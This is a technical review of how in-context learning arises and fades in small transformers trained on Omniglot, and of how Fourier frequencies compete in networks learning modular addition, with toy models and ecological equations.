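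*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple model of this handicap. The model's in-context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query, up to a limit. In one setting, a matching example can get at most e², or about 7.4, times the weight of a non-matching one. With three matching drawings and five others, at least 18% of the weight falls on wrong labels, so the loss cannot drop below about 0.20.

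Memorising has no such floor on its loss when the labels are noise-free. With 1,600 possible labels, the frequency-based estimator in their analysis would reach a loss below 0.20 after seeing a character about 3,500 times. Each character is the query about a million times in 50 million steps. A real network memorises very differently, but the example shows how a solution can be accurate on every training example and still be outcompeted by one with a lower loss.

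The ICL-only control can also miss an effect of width because it measures accuracy, which is the same whether a network puts 82% or 99% of its attention on the right label. Greater width could therefore improve the match, and with it the long-run prospects of ICL, without raising accuracy on ICL-only data.

In the model of Chan and colleagues, a gate selects whichever predictor has the lower expected error on a given input. The in-context predictor can therefore stop affecting the output without getting any worse. An imperfect match alone can explain why ICL is outgrown, but suppression also requires the circuits to share something.

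In 2025, Singh and colleagues removed ICL's disadvantage in the twelve-layer setup by making the three matching drawings identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorising was as hard as before. ICL then persisted, with no sign of decline during the run. Limited width can therefore make ICL fade only if IWL also has a long-run advantage. Competition for width could then explain why ICL weakens as IWL strengthens.

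### Capacity or learning speed

More characters should hurt ICL by crowding the residual stream, but they also take longer to memorise, which should protect it. When Singh and colleagues used more characters, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly. They also compared two datasets of 256,000 drawings each, one with 12,800 characters and the other with 1,600. ICL did better with 12,800 characters, each of which appeared less often. Slower memorisation evidently outweighed any extra crowding.

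Very uneven frequencies had the reverse effect. When a character's frequency was proportional to 1/rank, ICL peaked much later and declined slowly. With 1/rank², a few characters made up most of the data, and ICL never emerged. IWL could learn those few characters quickly, so the ICL circuit seems to have been blocked from forming rather than to have run out of capacity later.

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs to change the speed of one circuit without changing the network's size. Gibson and colleagues did this in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Memorisation came first when the number of processes was below a threshold. They slowed only the in-context circuit, by scaling down the gradient on one part of its attention, and the threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment they sped up memorisation by giving a late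 layer the identity of the process that had generated the sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold. The first change did not affect what the network could represent, so capacity cannot explain the doubling.

A similar test in the twelve-layer network would slow learning in the MLP layers at a width of 64. If ICL then declined as gently as in a wide network, speed could explain the width result. The reverse test would widen the network and lower the learning rate of IWL until the network memorised no faster than before. Very long runs would also help distinguish the two explanations, because a difference in speed changes when ICL fades, while spare capacity could let both circuits survive. Singh and colleagues found that ICL declined more gently in wider networks, but this does not show that the decline would ever stop.

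"Capacity" can also mean two things here. Extra width should help ICL survive if the circuits crowd each other out, but it should favour memorisation if memorisation is short of room. Gibson and colleagues found the second effect in a reduced model of their memorising circuit, where the number of processes it could usefully memorise grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identified the process. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports that widening the MLP layers also favoured memorisation. These results involve other tasks and other measures of width, so they don't contradict the twelve-layer experiments, but they do mean that a larger network will not necessarily keep its early solution longer.

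### Why weight decay can preserve or destroy ICL

Weight decay favors the more general solution in grokking, so Singh and colleagues tested whether it would also preserve ICL. They added the sum of the squared weights to the loss. As they raised the penalty to 10⁻⁴, ICL declined less and less until it no longer declined within the length of the runs, and IWL rose and then faded instead.

They inferred that the in-context learning (ICL) circuit needs less weight norm than the in-weights learning (IWL) circuit. This is plausible because a copying rule works for any number of characters, and the same reasoning applies in modular addition.

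Nguyen and Reddy found the reverse in their one-layer transformer, where decay on attention made ICL fade. The model solved by hand can reconcile the two results if each pathway has its own decay. As before, each pathway can persist down to an error of λ/g (decay divided by efficiency), and the lower level wins. Suppose that ICL has an efficiency of 1 and IWL an efficiency of 0.5:

| Decay on ICL | Decay on IWL | Lowest error for ICL | Lowest error for IWL | Survivor |
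|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | ICL |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | IWL |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | ICL |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not decided by decay |

When weight decay is equal on both circuits, the one that needs less norm to produce the same output survives. Strong enough extra decay on that circuit can reverse the outcome. In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, decay was ten million times as strong on attention as on the MLP, so by the formula in-context learning would have to be ten million times as efficient as memorisation to survive.

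The last row of the table corresponds to the original twelve-layer runs. Without decay, two pathways that do exactly the same job would stop growing, so the loss of ICL in those runs must have another cause, such as the imperfect match combined with competition for width.

Singh and colleagues also applied decay to one type of layer at a time. With decay on the MLP layers alone, ICL faded less, as in the third row. Earlier research had located memorised associations in MLP layers, so applying decay there was a fairly direct way to weaken the rival strategy. Decay on the image network had a similar effect, which is harder to interpret because both strategies need the image vectors. With decay on the attention layers alone, ICL still faded. That agrees with the second row but adds little, since ICL also faded without any decay.

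The MLP result is good evidence that ICL fades because of IWL and not just because training continues. It is weaker evidence about what the two compete for. Penalising the MLP would make IWL write less into the residual stream, but it would also leave more error for ICL to learn from, and we would expect either effect to preserve ICL.

Two details complicate the reconciliation. First, Singh and colleagues used Adam and put the penalty in the loss, so Adam divided each weight's decay term by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Weights with small gradients therefore decayed faster relative to their size, and a uniform penalty may have affected the two circuits unequally. Second, ICL became transient again at penalties above 10⁻⁴, although IWL performed poorly there. Since ICL had no strong competitor, suppression probably didn't cause this loss. The hand-solved model doesn't predict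 it either, because in that model a pathway under too much decay never forms.

The decay experiments changed the rival solution during training. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes an attempt to remove it afterwards, from transformers that had learned linear regression in context and then memorised their training tasks. The method deleted components of the weights to which the network's predictions were relatively insensitive. These components turned out to hold much of the memorised information. Deleting them from the second MLP layer recovered about half of the ICL performance lost since its peak earlier in training.

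At least part of the ability had therefore survived under the memorised solution. The missing half may have really weakened, or an imperfect removal may have damaged it. Turnbull and Simon propose that ICL is a rough early version of the memorising solution, not a separate circuit. This would also explain the recovery, because deleting the later refinements would bring the rough version back.

### Making memorisation the fast solution

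ICL came first in all these experiments because copying a label was easier to learn than memorising 1,600 of them. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) reversed the order in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (ICLR 2026). They trained four-layer transformers of width 128 on a simpler Omniglot task with two possible labels. The context held two labelled drawings, one of the query's character.

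The task gave each strategy a weakness. The label in the context was correct only 95% of the time, which limited ICL. Each character's true label had a 0.05% chance of flipping at every training step, so a memorised label went out of date after 2,000 steps on average.

The network relied mainly on ICL throughout the run when trained on all 1,623 Omniglot characters, but with only 100 it first relied on memorised labels and later switched to ICL. The smaller set is much quicker to memorise. If characters appear at random, it takes about 520 queries on average to see all 100 at least once, compared with about 12,900 for all 1,623.

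Ku and colleagues also added up the training loss for each strategy over a run in which the data favoured it. For the full set of characters, the total was lower for ICL than for IWL. In a second task, predicting points on a sine wave, IWL had the lower total, and it again came first and gave way to ICL under moderately stable conditions. In both tasks the strategy with the lower total appeared first, but the network did not always keep it.

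The reversal is strong evidence about order but weaker evidence about competition. The experiment measured preference by comparing the network's errors on two conflicting answers. Like other conflict tests, this does not distinguish suppression from outgrowing. The training schedule may also have contributed to the switch, because the learning rate declined along a cosine curve while the labels kept flipping. If the curve ended at zero, the rate was below 3% of its peak for the last 5,000 steps, during which each label flipped two or three times on average. The network could then no longer keep its memorised labels up to date, which would have given ICL an advantage even if the two circuits had shared nothing.

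## Competition for attention heads in a two-layer transformer

The twelve-layer experiments did not show which parts of the network ICL and IWL compete for. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced the loss of ICL in a two-layer transformer, which is small enough to analyse in detail. They found that the early and late strategies use the same second layer but depend on different behaviour in the first layer's attention heads.

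### The network and its tests

The network has two attention layers with eight heads each, a width of 64 and no MLP layers. Singh and colleagues trained it on Omniglot characters, which they flipped and rotated to obtain 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. Each input has five positions: a drawing, its label, a second drawing, its label, and the query. One of the two labelled drawings always shows the query's character, and each character always has the same label, so the network can either copy the label from the input or recall it from training, as in the twelve-layer task.

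Suppose that character X always has label 7 in training and character Y always has label 12. Four tests then separate the possible strategies when the query is X:

| Test | Labelled drawings in the context | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | X with 0, Y with 1 | 0 requires copying from the matching drawing |
| IWL | Two other characters with their own labels | 7 requires recall alone |
| CIWL | Two other characters, one of them with label 7 | 7 requires recall, but the label is there to copy |
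| Flip | X with 12, Y with 7 | 12 if ICL dominates, 7 if recall dominates |

On every test except IWL, the score compares only the logits of the two labels in the context, so chance is 50%.

ICL appeared first and dominated on the Flip test. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network used both strategies but relied steadily less on ICL. By the end, ICL had disappeared and accuracy on the Flip test was zero.

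Singh and colleagues call the strategy that replaced it context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The weights store which label belongs to the query's character, but the network can give that label only if it appears somewhere in the context, whichever drawing it is paired with. The final network scored 98.7% on the CIWL test. On the IWL test, which measures pure recall, it reached only 0.08% (chance was 0.008%), even in a run 16 times as long.

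### How the two strategies use the same second layer

At each position, an attention head scores that position and every earlier one, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position.

ICL uses a two-step circuit. At each label, a first-layer head attends to the drawing just before it and copies information about that drawing into the label's position. At the query, a second-layer head, called an induction head, attends to a label whose position holds information about a drawing similar to the query, and copies that label to the output.

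In CIWL, the first-layer heads at each label attend to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. Singh and colleagues believe these heads turn the label into something like a typical drawing of its character. The second layer could then compare the query with that stored prototype exactly as it did before with the drawing in the context. They could not verify this conversion directly, but several interventions support the rest of the mechanism.

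When individual second-layer heads were forced to put a chosen share of their attention on the correct label, the output followed that share almost perfectly, which confirms that the heads copy whatever label they attend to. The first layer affects the output almost entirely through the second layer. Deleting its direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy on the CIWL test only from 98.7% to 98.5%, but deleting its contribution to what the second-layer heads match against lowered accuracy to 57.5%, and deleting its contribution to what they copy lowered it to 59.3%.

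To locate the change from ICL to CIWL, Singh and colleagues took copies of the network saved at different points in training and replaced each copy's second layer and output weights with those from the end of training. Every copy saved after the initial plateau still behaved much as it had with its original weights. A network from the ICL phase therefore performs ICL even with a second layer from the CIWL phase.

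In the reverse experiment, they fixed the embedding and first layer at one point in training and took the rest of the model from later points. The model still behaved as it had at the earlier point, so the change must lie in the embedding or the first layer. The swaps do not distinguish between these two, but the recorded attention patterns show labels attending less to the preceding drawing and more to themselves.

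The decline in attention to the preceding drawing is more direct evidence of suppression than a conflict test can provide, because it weakens a component that in-context learning depends on, however strong the competing solution is.

### Attention weights that sum to one

Suppose a first-layer head at a label gives attention p to the preceding drawing and the remaining 1 − p to the label itself. The ICL circuit works best with p near 1, and CIWL works best with p near 0. A head can split its attention, but it cannot fully support both circuits because the two weights must sum to 1. The logits of two circuits have no such constraint and can rise together without limit.

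The softmax doesn't determine which side gains. Let u_prev and u_self measure how much more information from the drawing and from the label would lower the loss. If training adjusts the two attention scores directly, gradient descent gives, up to a constant,

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²(u_prev − u_self).

The head's attention shifts towards the more useful position. It shifts slowly when nearly all the attention is on one position, because the factor p²(1 − p)² is about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

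*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a simplified head in which training changes both the attention scores and the information at each position. It proves that attention eventually concentrates on one position, and that the position with the most useful information at the start stays ahead throughout, so in this model the early leader would keep the head's attention.

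Something else must therefore cause the switch from ICL to CIWL, probably that attending to the label becomes more useful as training continues. CIWL has to store 12,800 associations, and early in training, when most of these are missing, the preceding drawing is the better source. The difference in learning speed explains why ICL comes first. Because a head's total attention is fixed, a head that switches to the label gives up the drawing.

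The network has eight first-layer heads, so some could in principle serve each strategy. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) reports such a division of labour in a similar two-layer network trained on data that only ICL could solve. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous position and helped the second layer find the right label, while the other five mainly affected what the second layer copied. With the second layer's attention held fixed, removing the three left accuracy at 99.85%, but removing the five lowered it to 34%.

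Competition within a head leads to competition across the network only if CIWL keeps benefiting from more heads. The 2025 experiments offer some indirect evidence that it does. On average, the second-layer heads put only about 80% of their attention on the correct label. Sharpening one head's attention made that head perform better on its own but often made the whole network perform worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads store the many associations jointly, in overlapping form, and therefore depend closely on one another. If the first layer works the same way, each additional head that attends to labels could lower the loss a little further.

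Another of their experiments is harder to explain by competition for heads. They identified the three first-layer heads that ICL had relied on, then trained again from the same starting weights with those heads removed throughout. Other heads took over, and ICL appeared slightly later and faded somewhat more slowly. If a shortage of heads caused the fading, one might expect ICL to fade faster with five heads than with eight. However, removing heads could also have slowed CIWL, so the result doesn't settle whether a shortage was the cause.

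A more direct test would replace the softmax with attention whose weights need not sum to one. This can change attention patterns considerably without making a network worse. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that language models with unnormalised attention reached comparable validation loss but did not form attention sinks, which are positions that collect a large share of the attention. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves for one task that softmax attention must form a sink, while ReLU-based attention can solve the task without one. Singh and colleagues did not train a network without this constraint, so the role of the fixed total is inferred from where the heads attend.

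### How CIWL helps ICL to form

Because the two strategies share the second layer, learning one can also help the network learn the other. Singh and colleagues trained the network on data that only ICL could solve, by assigning new labels to the characters in each input. The loss stayed near log 2 (0.69) for a long time, which is the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context. ICL had formed much sooner on the original data, which could be solved without it.

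They then repeated the ICL-only training with the second layer and output weights fixed at their final values from an ordinary run, which had ended in CIWL. With these weights, the network learned ICL quickly.

Those weights had passed through an ICL phase, so they might have kept some trace of it. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on data on which only CIWL worked and took second-layer weights from different points in that run. Weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences made ICL possible. Earlier weights did not, presumably because the second layer had not yet learned anything useful. Later weights also failed, probably because they had become too specialised for CIWL.

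The 2024 study by Singh and colleagues suggests why this help is so valuable. They divided the induction circuit into three parts: the first-layer heads, the matching step in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. Each part is of little use without the others, so the loss plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly. When they trained each part with the others already working, more characters slowed matching and more labels slowed copying. With 12,800 of each, both steps should be hard to learn. CIWL also requires copying, so learning it can train that part of the ICL circuit before the first layer is ready.

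Once CIWL is complete, it no longer helps ICL form. Singh and colleagues took saved copies of the model from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the ordinary data, which both strategies can solve. ICL appeared and then faded as usual in the early copies, but never appeared in the later ones. Two plausible reasons the ICL circuit was blocked are that CIWL had already removed most of the error and that its heads already attended to the labels. The experiment does not show which of these is responsible.

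### What happens to CIWL without ICL

Singh and colleagues also prevented every first-layer head from attending to the previous position and trained the model on the ordinary data. ICL could not form, but CIWL developed along nearly the same curve as before.

The control shows that CIWL doesn't need ICL as an intermediate step. Turnbull and Simon treat the general solution as an early approximation to the memorising one. If ICL were an early approximation to CIWL, removing it should have disrupted CIWL's development, but CIWL developed almost unchanged. In this network, at least, ICL depends on a component that CIWL doesn't need.

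The result also indicates that the competition is very uneven, since the net effect of ICL on CIWL was much weaker than the effect of CIWL on ICL. If the two competed only for the remaining error, removing ICL should leave more error for CIWL to learn from and so speed it up. Any such speedup was small. ICL may have both hindered CIWL and helped it by training the second layer that CIWL uses, with the two effects cancelling out.

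### The toy loss

Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a small mathematical model. A vector a represents the part of the first layer that ICL needs, and a vector d the part that CIWL needs. Two further vectors, b and c, represent the shared second layer. Stars mark the values that training should reach, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every component of one vector by every component of the other. The losses of the two mechanisms are

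L_ICL = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

L_CIWL = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖².

Because each mechanism is a product, all its parts have to be in place before its loss falls much. The network minimises

L = (L_ICL + μ)·L_CIWL + α‖a⊗d‖².

If μ is zero, either mechanism alone can bring the first term to zero. A positive μ gives CIWL a long-run advantage, because even perfect ICL leaves a loss of μ·L_CIWL. The last term equals α‖a‖²‖d‖², so it penalises the network only when a and d are both nonzero.

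Gradient descent in small steps gives

da/dt = −L_CIWL·∂L_ICL/∂a − 2α‖d‖²a

dd/dt = −(L_ICL + μ)·∂L_CIWL/∂d − 2α‖a‖²d.

Suppose first that α is zero. As the network learns CIWL, L_CIWL approaches zero and so does the entire gradient on a. ICL then neither strengthens nor weakens, so a keeps the value it had reached. The two-pathway model without weight decay behaved the same way.

With α above zero, the penalty remains after L_CIWL has vanished. Taking the product of the equation for a with 2a gives

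d‖a‖²/dt = −4α‖a‖²‖d‖².

This is the interaction term of the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, with ‖a‖² and ‖d‖² as the two population sizes. ICL no longer has a growth term, so ‖a‖² shrinks exponentially once ‖d‖² has settled.

A simplified version shows how μ and α combine. Replace a and d with single numbers whose targets are 1, treat b and c as already learned, and start a and d at zero. Let a learn eight times as fast as d. This roughly matches the original simulations, where a had 20 components and d had 160, because larger vectors learn more slowly. Solving the equations gives these end states:

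| α | μ | Fast mechanism a | Slow mechanism d | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | Slow mechanism blocked |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | Both stay |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Fast mechanism excludes the slow one |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.35 | Both stay, the slow one only in part |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Fast mechanism suppressed |

When μ is zero, the fast mechanism wins with or without a competition term. When both μ and α are positive, the loss is lowest with a at zero and d at its target, as Singh and colleagues point out, but training may not reach that minimum. At α = 0.1, the simplified model loses the fast mechanism only if μ is above about 0.076. Below that, the penalty keeps the slow mechanism from growing enough to displace the fast one. A long-run advantage is therefore necessary for the slow mechanism to take over in this model, but not always sufficient.

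Singh and colleagues ran the full model with μ and α both at 0.1. In most of 12 runs from random starts, ICL formed and then faded, though some runs never left the initial plateau. CIWL also worsened briefly in the simulations, just as ICL was nearly complete. They had not deliberately built this effect into the model, but they then found a similar worsening in the transformer's loss curves.

The toy loss's main weakness is that it assumes the competition it is supposed to describe. Singh and colleagues added the term α‖a⊗d‖² to represent the opposing demands on the first layer, rather than deriving it from attention. Softmax would give a different constraint, because attention of p on the drawing and 1 − p on the label always sums to 1. The penalty instead lets both be small at once, or both be large with a higher loss. So the model shows that a penalty on having both mechanisms is enough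 to suppress the early one, but not that transformers have such a penalty.

The term is also symmetric, which fits poorly with the control that blocked ICL. In the simplified model with μ = α = 0.1, d takes more than ten times as long to reach 0.9 when a is present as when a is held at zero. In the transformer, however, preventing ICL made little difference to CIWL. Some of the discrepancy might arise because ICL helps train the second layer, which the simplified model treats as already trained.

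### Identical drawings in the context and the query

The toy loss led to the prediction that, if μ gives CIWL its long-run advantage, removing μ's equivalent from the data should let the faster strategy stay. Singh and colleagues looked for what μ might represent in the real task. ICL has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, and that drawing varies between inputs, whereas CIWL matches the query with a label that is always the same.

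They therefore made the matching drawing in the context an exact copy of the query, the same change that preserved ICL in the twelve-layer network. In the two-layer network, accuracy on the Flip test rose to 100% and stayed there. The twelve-layer result is less conclusive because the ordinary run used for comparison was too short for ICL to fade completely.

This success is good evidence that an imperfect match puts ICL at a disadvantage in the long run. It provides little evidence about the competition term, because when μ = 0, ICL persists in the toy loss for any value of α. Testing α would require leaving the disadvantage in place and relieving the conflict in the first layer, for example with the unnormalised attention described above.

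Exact copies of the query in the context also make ICL easier to learn. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025), Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on sequences of labelled images. On Omniglot, these copies made ICL stronger and less transient, and a single copy was enough. On three sets of more complex images, ICL appeared only when the context contained copies. They attribute this to a simpler matching step, which lets the heads that attend to the previous position form sooner. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) likewise reports that repetition within the context speeds up the learning of ICL.

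The matched drawings may therefore have changed the speed of ICL as well as its long-run loss. In the toy loss, greater speed alone would not make ICL last. At μ = α = 0.1, the simplified model has only one stable end state, with the fast mechanism at zero, so a faster start would only make ICL appear earlier.

### Fading without weight decay

The published settings for the two-layer network list the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 32 sequences, but no weight decay. The 2024 study from the same group also lists Adam without weight decay. ICL therefore very likely faded here without weight decay, as Singh and colleagues had already seen in the twelve-layer network.

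Without weight decay, two pathways that do the same job and interact only through the remaining error don't weaken each other. If the CIWL and ICL logits were simply added under cross-entropy, CIWL could outgrow ICL, but this would not turn the first-layer heads away from the preceding drawings. A fixed total of attention can do so, because a head must weaken one connection to strengthen another. The toy loss also has no weight decay, and its competition term plays the same role as the fixed attention total.

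### How far the explanation extends

The two-layer result is rather sensitive to the setup. ICL appeared only when the network learned its own representation of positions, and not with two other standard methods. With 1,600 characters and 20 drawings of each, ICL rose and fell but never dominated the Flip test, and with five drawings of each it did not appear at all. When Singh and colleagues added MLP layers, the pattern was similar with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, but with five drawings ICL faded and later returned. They concentrated on networks without MLP layers partly because this return made it hard to tell which strategy the network would end up using.

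Competition for induction circuits can't explain every case in which a general strategy gives way to memorisation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* describes the same kind of transition in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads. In that task, the network has to infer the probabilities behind a sequence of random draws and has no matching example to copy.

Later experiments also suggest that how a network is built can change how much of the early strategy survives. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) returned to Omniglot with fixed labels and again found that ICL rose early, then gradually declined as IWL improved. Networks that reused the same layers several times relied on ICL more than an ordinary network of the same effective depth, sometimes at the expense of IWL. A network that started shallow and gained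 layers during training appeared to keep both abilities.

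## Competition among equally good circuits in modular addition

In the cases so far, the later solution had some long-run advantage over the earlier one. When two pathways are equally efficient, the hand-solved model predicts that neither will take over and that a head start will have a permanent effect. In 2024, Ding and colleagues studied this kind of competition in modular addition. They compared the frequencies from which a network can build the general rule, rather than comparing that rule with memorisation. They also tried to fit ecological equations to the measured strengths of these frequencies.

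### Splitting an embedding into circles

Their network adds numbers modulo p = 59. An embedding matrix gives each number n a vector E_n of d = 128 trainable weights. The vectors for the two inputs go into an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which computes a logit for each possible answer. They trained the network on 80% of the pairs for 30,000 steps, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.5.

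A Fourier transform splits the embedding into circles. For frequency k, it computes

F_k = Σ_n exp(−2πi·kn/p)·E_n,

where the sum runs over all 59 numbers. The squared length of F_k is the circle's signal. On the circle of frequency k, the number n sits at the angle 2πkn/p. Frequencies k and p − k give the same circle, so there are 29 different ones.

No circle is better suited to the task than any other. If we multiply every number by the same nonzero m modulo 59, sums remain correct, because m(a + b) = ma + mb. This relabelling turns the circle of frequency k into the circle of frequency mk, and a suitable m can turn any circle into any other. Only the random starting weights and the random choice of training pairs favour some circles over others.

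Ding and colleagues recorded every circle's signal, which measures its size in the embedding, throughout training. With random starting weights of variance 1, the signals begin with an average of about p × d = 7,550 and typically differ from it by 9%. By the end of training, three to five circles usually had a large signal, and the rest had shrunk almost to zero. The signal is an imperfect measure of a circle's strength because the circle's contribution to the correct logit also depends on the MLP.

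### The effect of a head start

To test whether the surviving circles had started out stronger, Ding and colleagues fixed ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with different MLP weights and training pairs. The correlation between a circle's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85. The circle with the largest signal did not always survive, and the correlation overstates how well the initial signal predicts a single run because it uses averages over many runs.

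In a direct test of the head start, one circle survived in nearly every run when its initial signal was raised far above the average, and rarely survived when the signal was lowered far below it. The head start therefore affects survival and isn't just a sign of some other advantage.

Weight decay made all the signals shrink at first, but circles whose signals shrank more slowly were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used both the initial signal and its early rate of change predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. But if four of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle dies would be right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is impressive only if its data had a more even split between surviving and dead circles.

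These results show no late takeover like the one in grokking. A circle's small early lead or slow start is unrelated to its long-run efficiency, so there is no better circle to replace the leaders later. All the circles support the same correct sum, so it's impossible to tell from the network's answers which ones won.

### Why one circle is not enough

Ding and colleagues removed all but one, two or three circles from trained networks. With one circle the network could not do the task, with two its loss was still considerable, and with three its loss was close to zero. This suggests that the circles do more than compete, since competition alone might be expected to leave a single winner.

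Under the cosine rule described earlier, a single circle gives the closest wrong answer almost as large a logit as the correct one. The following table gives the smallest lead of the correct answer over any wrong one, when each circle has an amplitude of 1, for a few sets of frequencies chosen for illustration:

| Frequencies | Smallest lead | Amplitude needed for a lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | about 1,760 |
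| 1 and 2 | 0.03 | about 350 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 1, 4 and 16 | 1.12 | 9 |

A second circle helps because it separates answers that the first barely separates. Although every circle is equally good alone, frequencies 1 and 8 work about eleven times as well together as 1 and 2.

He, Wang and colleagues measured the same benefit in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), using constructed networks with 128 neurons that added numbers modulo 23. With the size of the weights held fixed, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four and practically zero with all eleven. So the frequencies partly complement each other, and any competition between them must come from something other than the task.

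In another experiment, Ding and colleagues set all but two circles to zero in the initial embedding. When they kept the two that had ended up strongest in an earlier run from the same embedding, the network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with only those two. When they kept two random circles, others grew back from zero, and at least three survived. The zeroed circles stayed near zero when the existing pair could solve the task, but grew when it couldn't. This is good evidence that circles block others by reducing the remaining error, and better evidence of interaction than the head-start experiments, which measured only how changing a circle affected that circle's own survival.

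### Weight decay and embedding size

Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. As Ding and colleagues raised the decay, the number of survivors gradually fell. They interpret weight decay as the limit on resources that makes the circles compete.

However, a circle that survives without weight decay may be left-over noise that the network never learned to use, because the embedding starts with a substantial signal at every frequency and little removes it without decay. With a weight decay of 0.5 and their learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies every weight by 0.995 before adding the gradient's contribution. A circle that the gradient does not reinforce loses 99% of its signal in about 460 steps. Weight decay can therefore eliminate a circle that has no rival, so the sweep alone does not establish competition.

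Ding and colleagues varied the embedding dimension d from 16 to 128 and found that more circles survived in larger embeddings. They compare the embedding size to the total resources of an ecosystem. But a shortage of room in the final embedding can't be the whole explanation, because each circle needs only two dimensions. Even a 16-dimensional embedding has room for eight circles, and five circles fill less than a tenth of a 128-dimensional one.

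A larger embedding also makes the circles' initial signals more equal. Their typical spread is 1/√d, or 25% for d = 16 and 9% for d = 128. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues gave two circles most of the initial signal and varied the ratio between them. The stronger circle always survived, and the weaker one survived more often when its initial signal was closer to the stronger one's. More equal starts could therefore account for some of the extra survivors.

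Extra dimensions can also help during training even if the final solution doesn't use them. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers of width 128 on addition modulo 97. After grokking, 8 to 13 directions in each weight matrix were enough to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values. But when they limited the number of independent directions in the embedding from the start, 15 of 20 runs failed to grok.

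### Fitting ecological equations

Ding and colleagues first modelled the signals x₁ to x₂₉ with a system that contained linear terms and products of pairs:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij·x_j + Σ_j Σ_(k≥j) β_ijk·x_j·x_k.

The fit had an R² near 1, so it accounted for almost all the variation in the growth rates. But when they used the fitted equations to reproduce a whole training run, errors built up and the calculation became unstable. They attributed this to overfitting. With 29 circles, each equation has 29 linear and 435 quadratic coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from the signals of a single run.

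This failure doesn't refute the Lotka–Volterra equations, which are much more restrictive than the fitted system. In those equations, every term in the growth of x_i contains x_i itself, so each circle has only 30 coefficients: its own growth rate and 29 interactions. In the fitted system, the product of two other circles' variables could also change x_i. Ding and colleagues did not report fitting the restricted version.

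They instead dropped the products and added a constant, b_i:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij·x_j + b_i.

This linear system also has 30 coefficients per circle, and it reproduced the measured curves well, even when they fitted it with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. From the signs of the remaining coefficients, they concluded that some pairs of circles compete and others collaborate.

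A good linear fit shows that the curves are smooth and simple enough to summarise with a linear system, but it gives little information about what determines which circuits win. A linear system that converges and has an invertible coefficient matrix reaches the same end state from every starting point. In the experiments, the end state depended strongly on the starting point, so the coefficients would have to differ between runs. Each fit therefore describes one run rather than a general law of competition.

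The linear system matches the network better than Lotka–Volterra in one respect. The zeroed circles grew back, which the constant b_i allows, whereas a species that starts at zero in the Lotka–Volterra equations stays there. In the network, the MLP's random weights can pass a gradient to a circle that is absent from the embedding.

The coefficients are not evidence of cause and effect either. Suppose two circles decay without interacting, with signals A = e^(−t) and B = 2e^(−t). The true equation for the first is dA/dt = −A, but dA/dt = −B/2 fits the data exactly as well and makes B look like a competitor. Lasso would select the false equation because its coefficient is smaller, unless the researcher had first rescaled the signals. Dead circles in a real run all shrink under the same decay, so this problem is hard to avoid. Ding and colleagues fitted only the first 1,000 steps because decay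 dominates afterwards, but decay also acts during those steps.

Causal evidence would require intervening on one circle and measuring another. For example, an experimenter could double circle B's signal at step 200 and check whether circle A then shrinks faster than in an otherwise identical run.

### Deriving the race from gradient descent

Later work derived the growth of the frequencies from the training rule. He and colleagues studied two-layer networks without a shared embedding, in which each neuron has its own input weights for every number. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its amplitude in the input weights and β its amplitude in the output weights. Let D measure how far the two waves are out of alignment. While all weights are small, gradient descent gives approximately

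dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos D

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos D,

and D moves towards zero. A frequency that starts large and well aligned grows first and ends up dominating the neuron. He and colleagues call this competition, but no term in the equations for one frequency involves another.

The lead widens because growth is faster than exponential. Once the waves align and the two amplitudes settle into a fixed ratio, both equations reduce to dx/dt = x² in suitable units. Two frequencies with starting amplitudes of 1 and 0.9 reach 10 and 4.7, then 100 and 8.3. The weaker frequency has still grown ninefold, so the stronger one has outgrown it without suppressing it. A small head start also became a large one in the hand-solved model for pathways of three or more weights.

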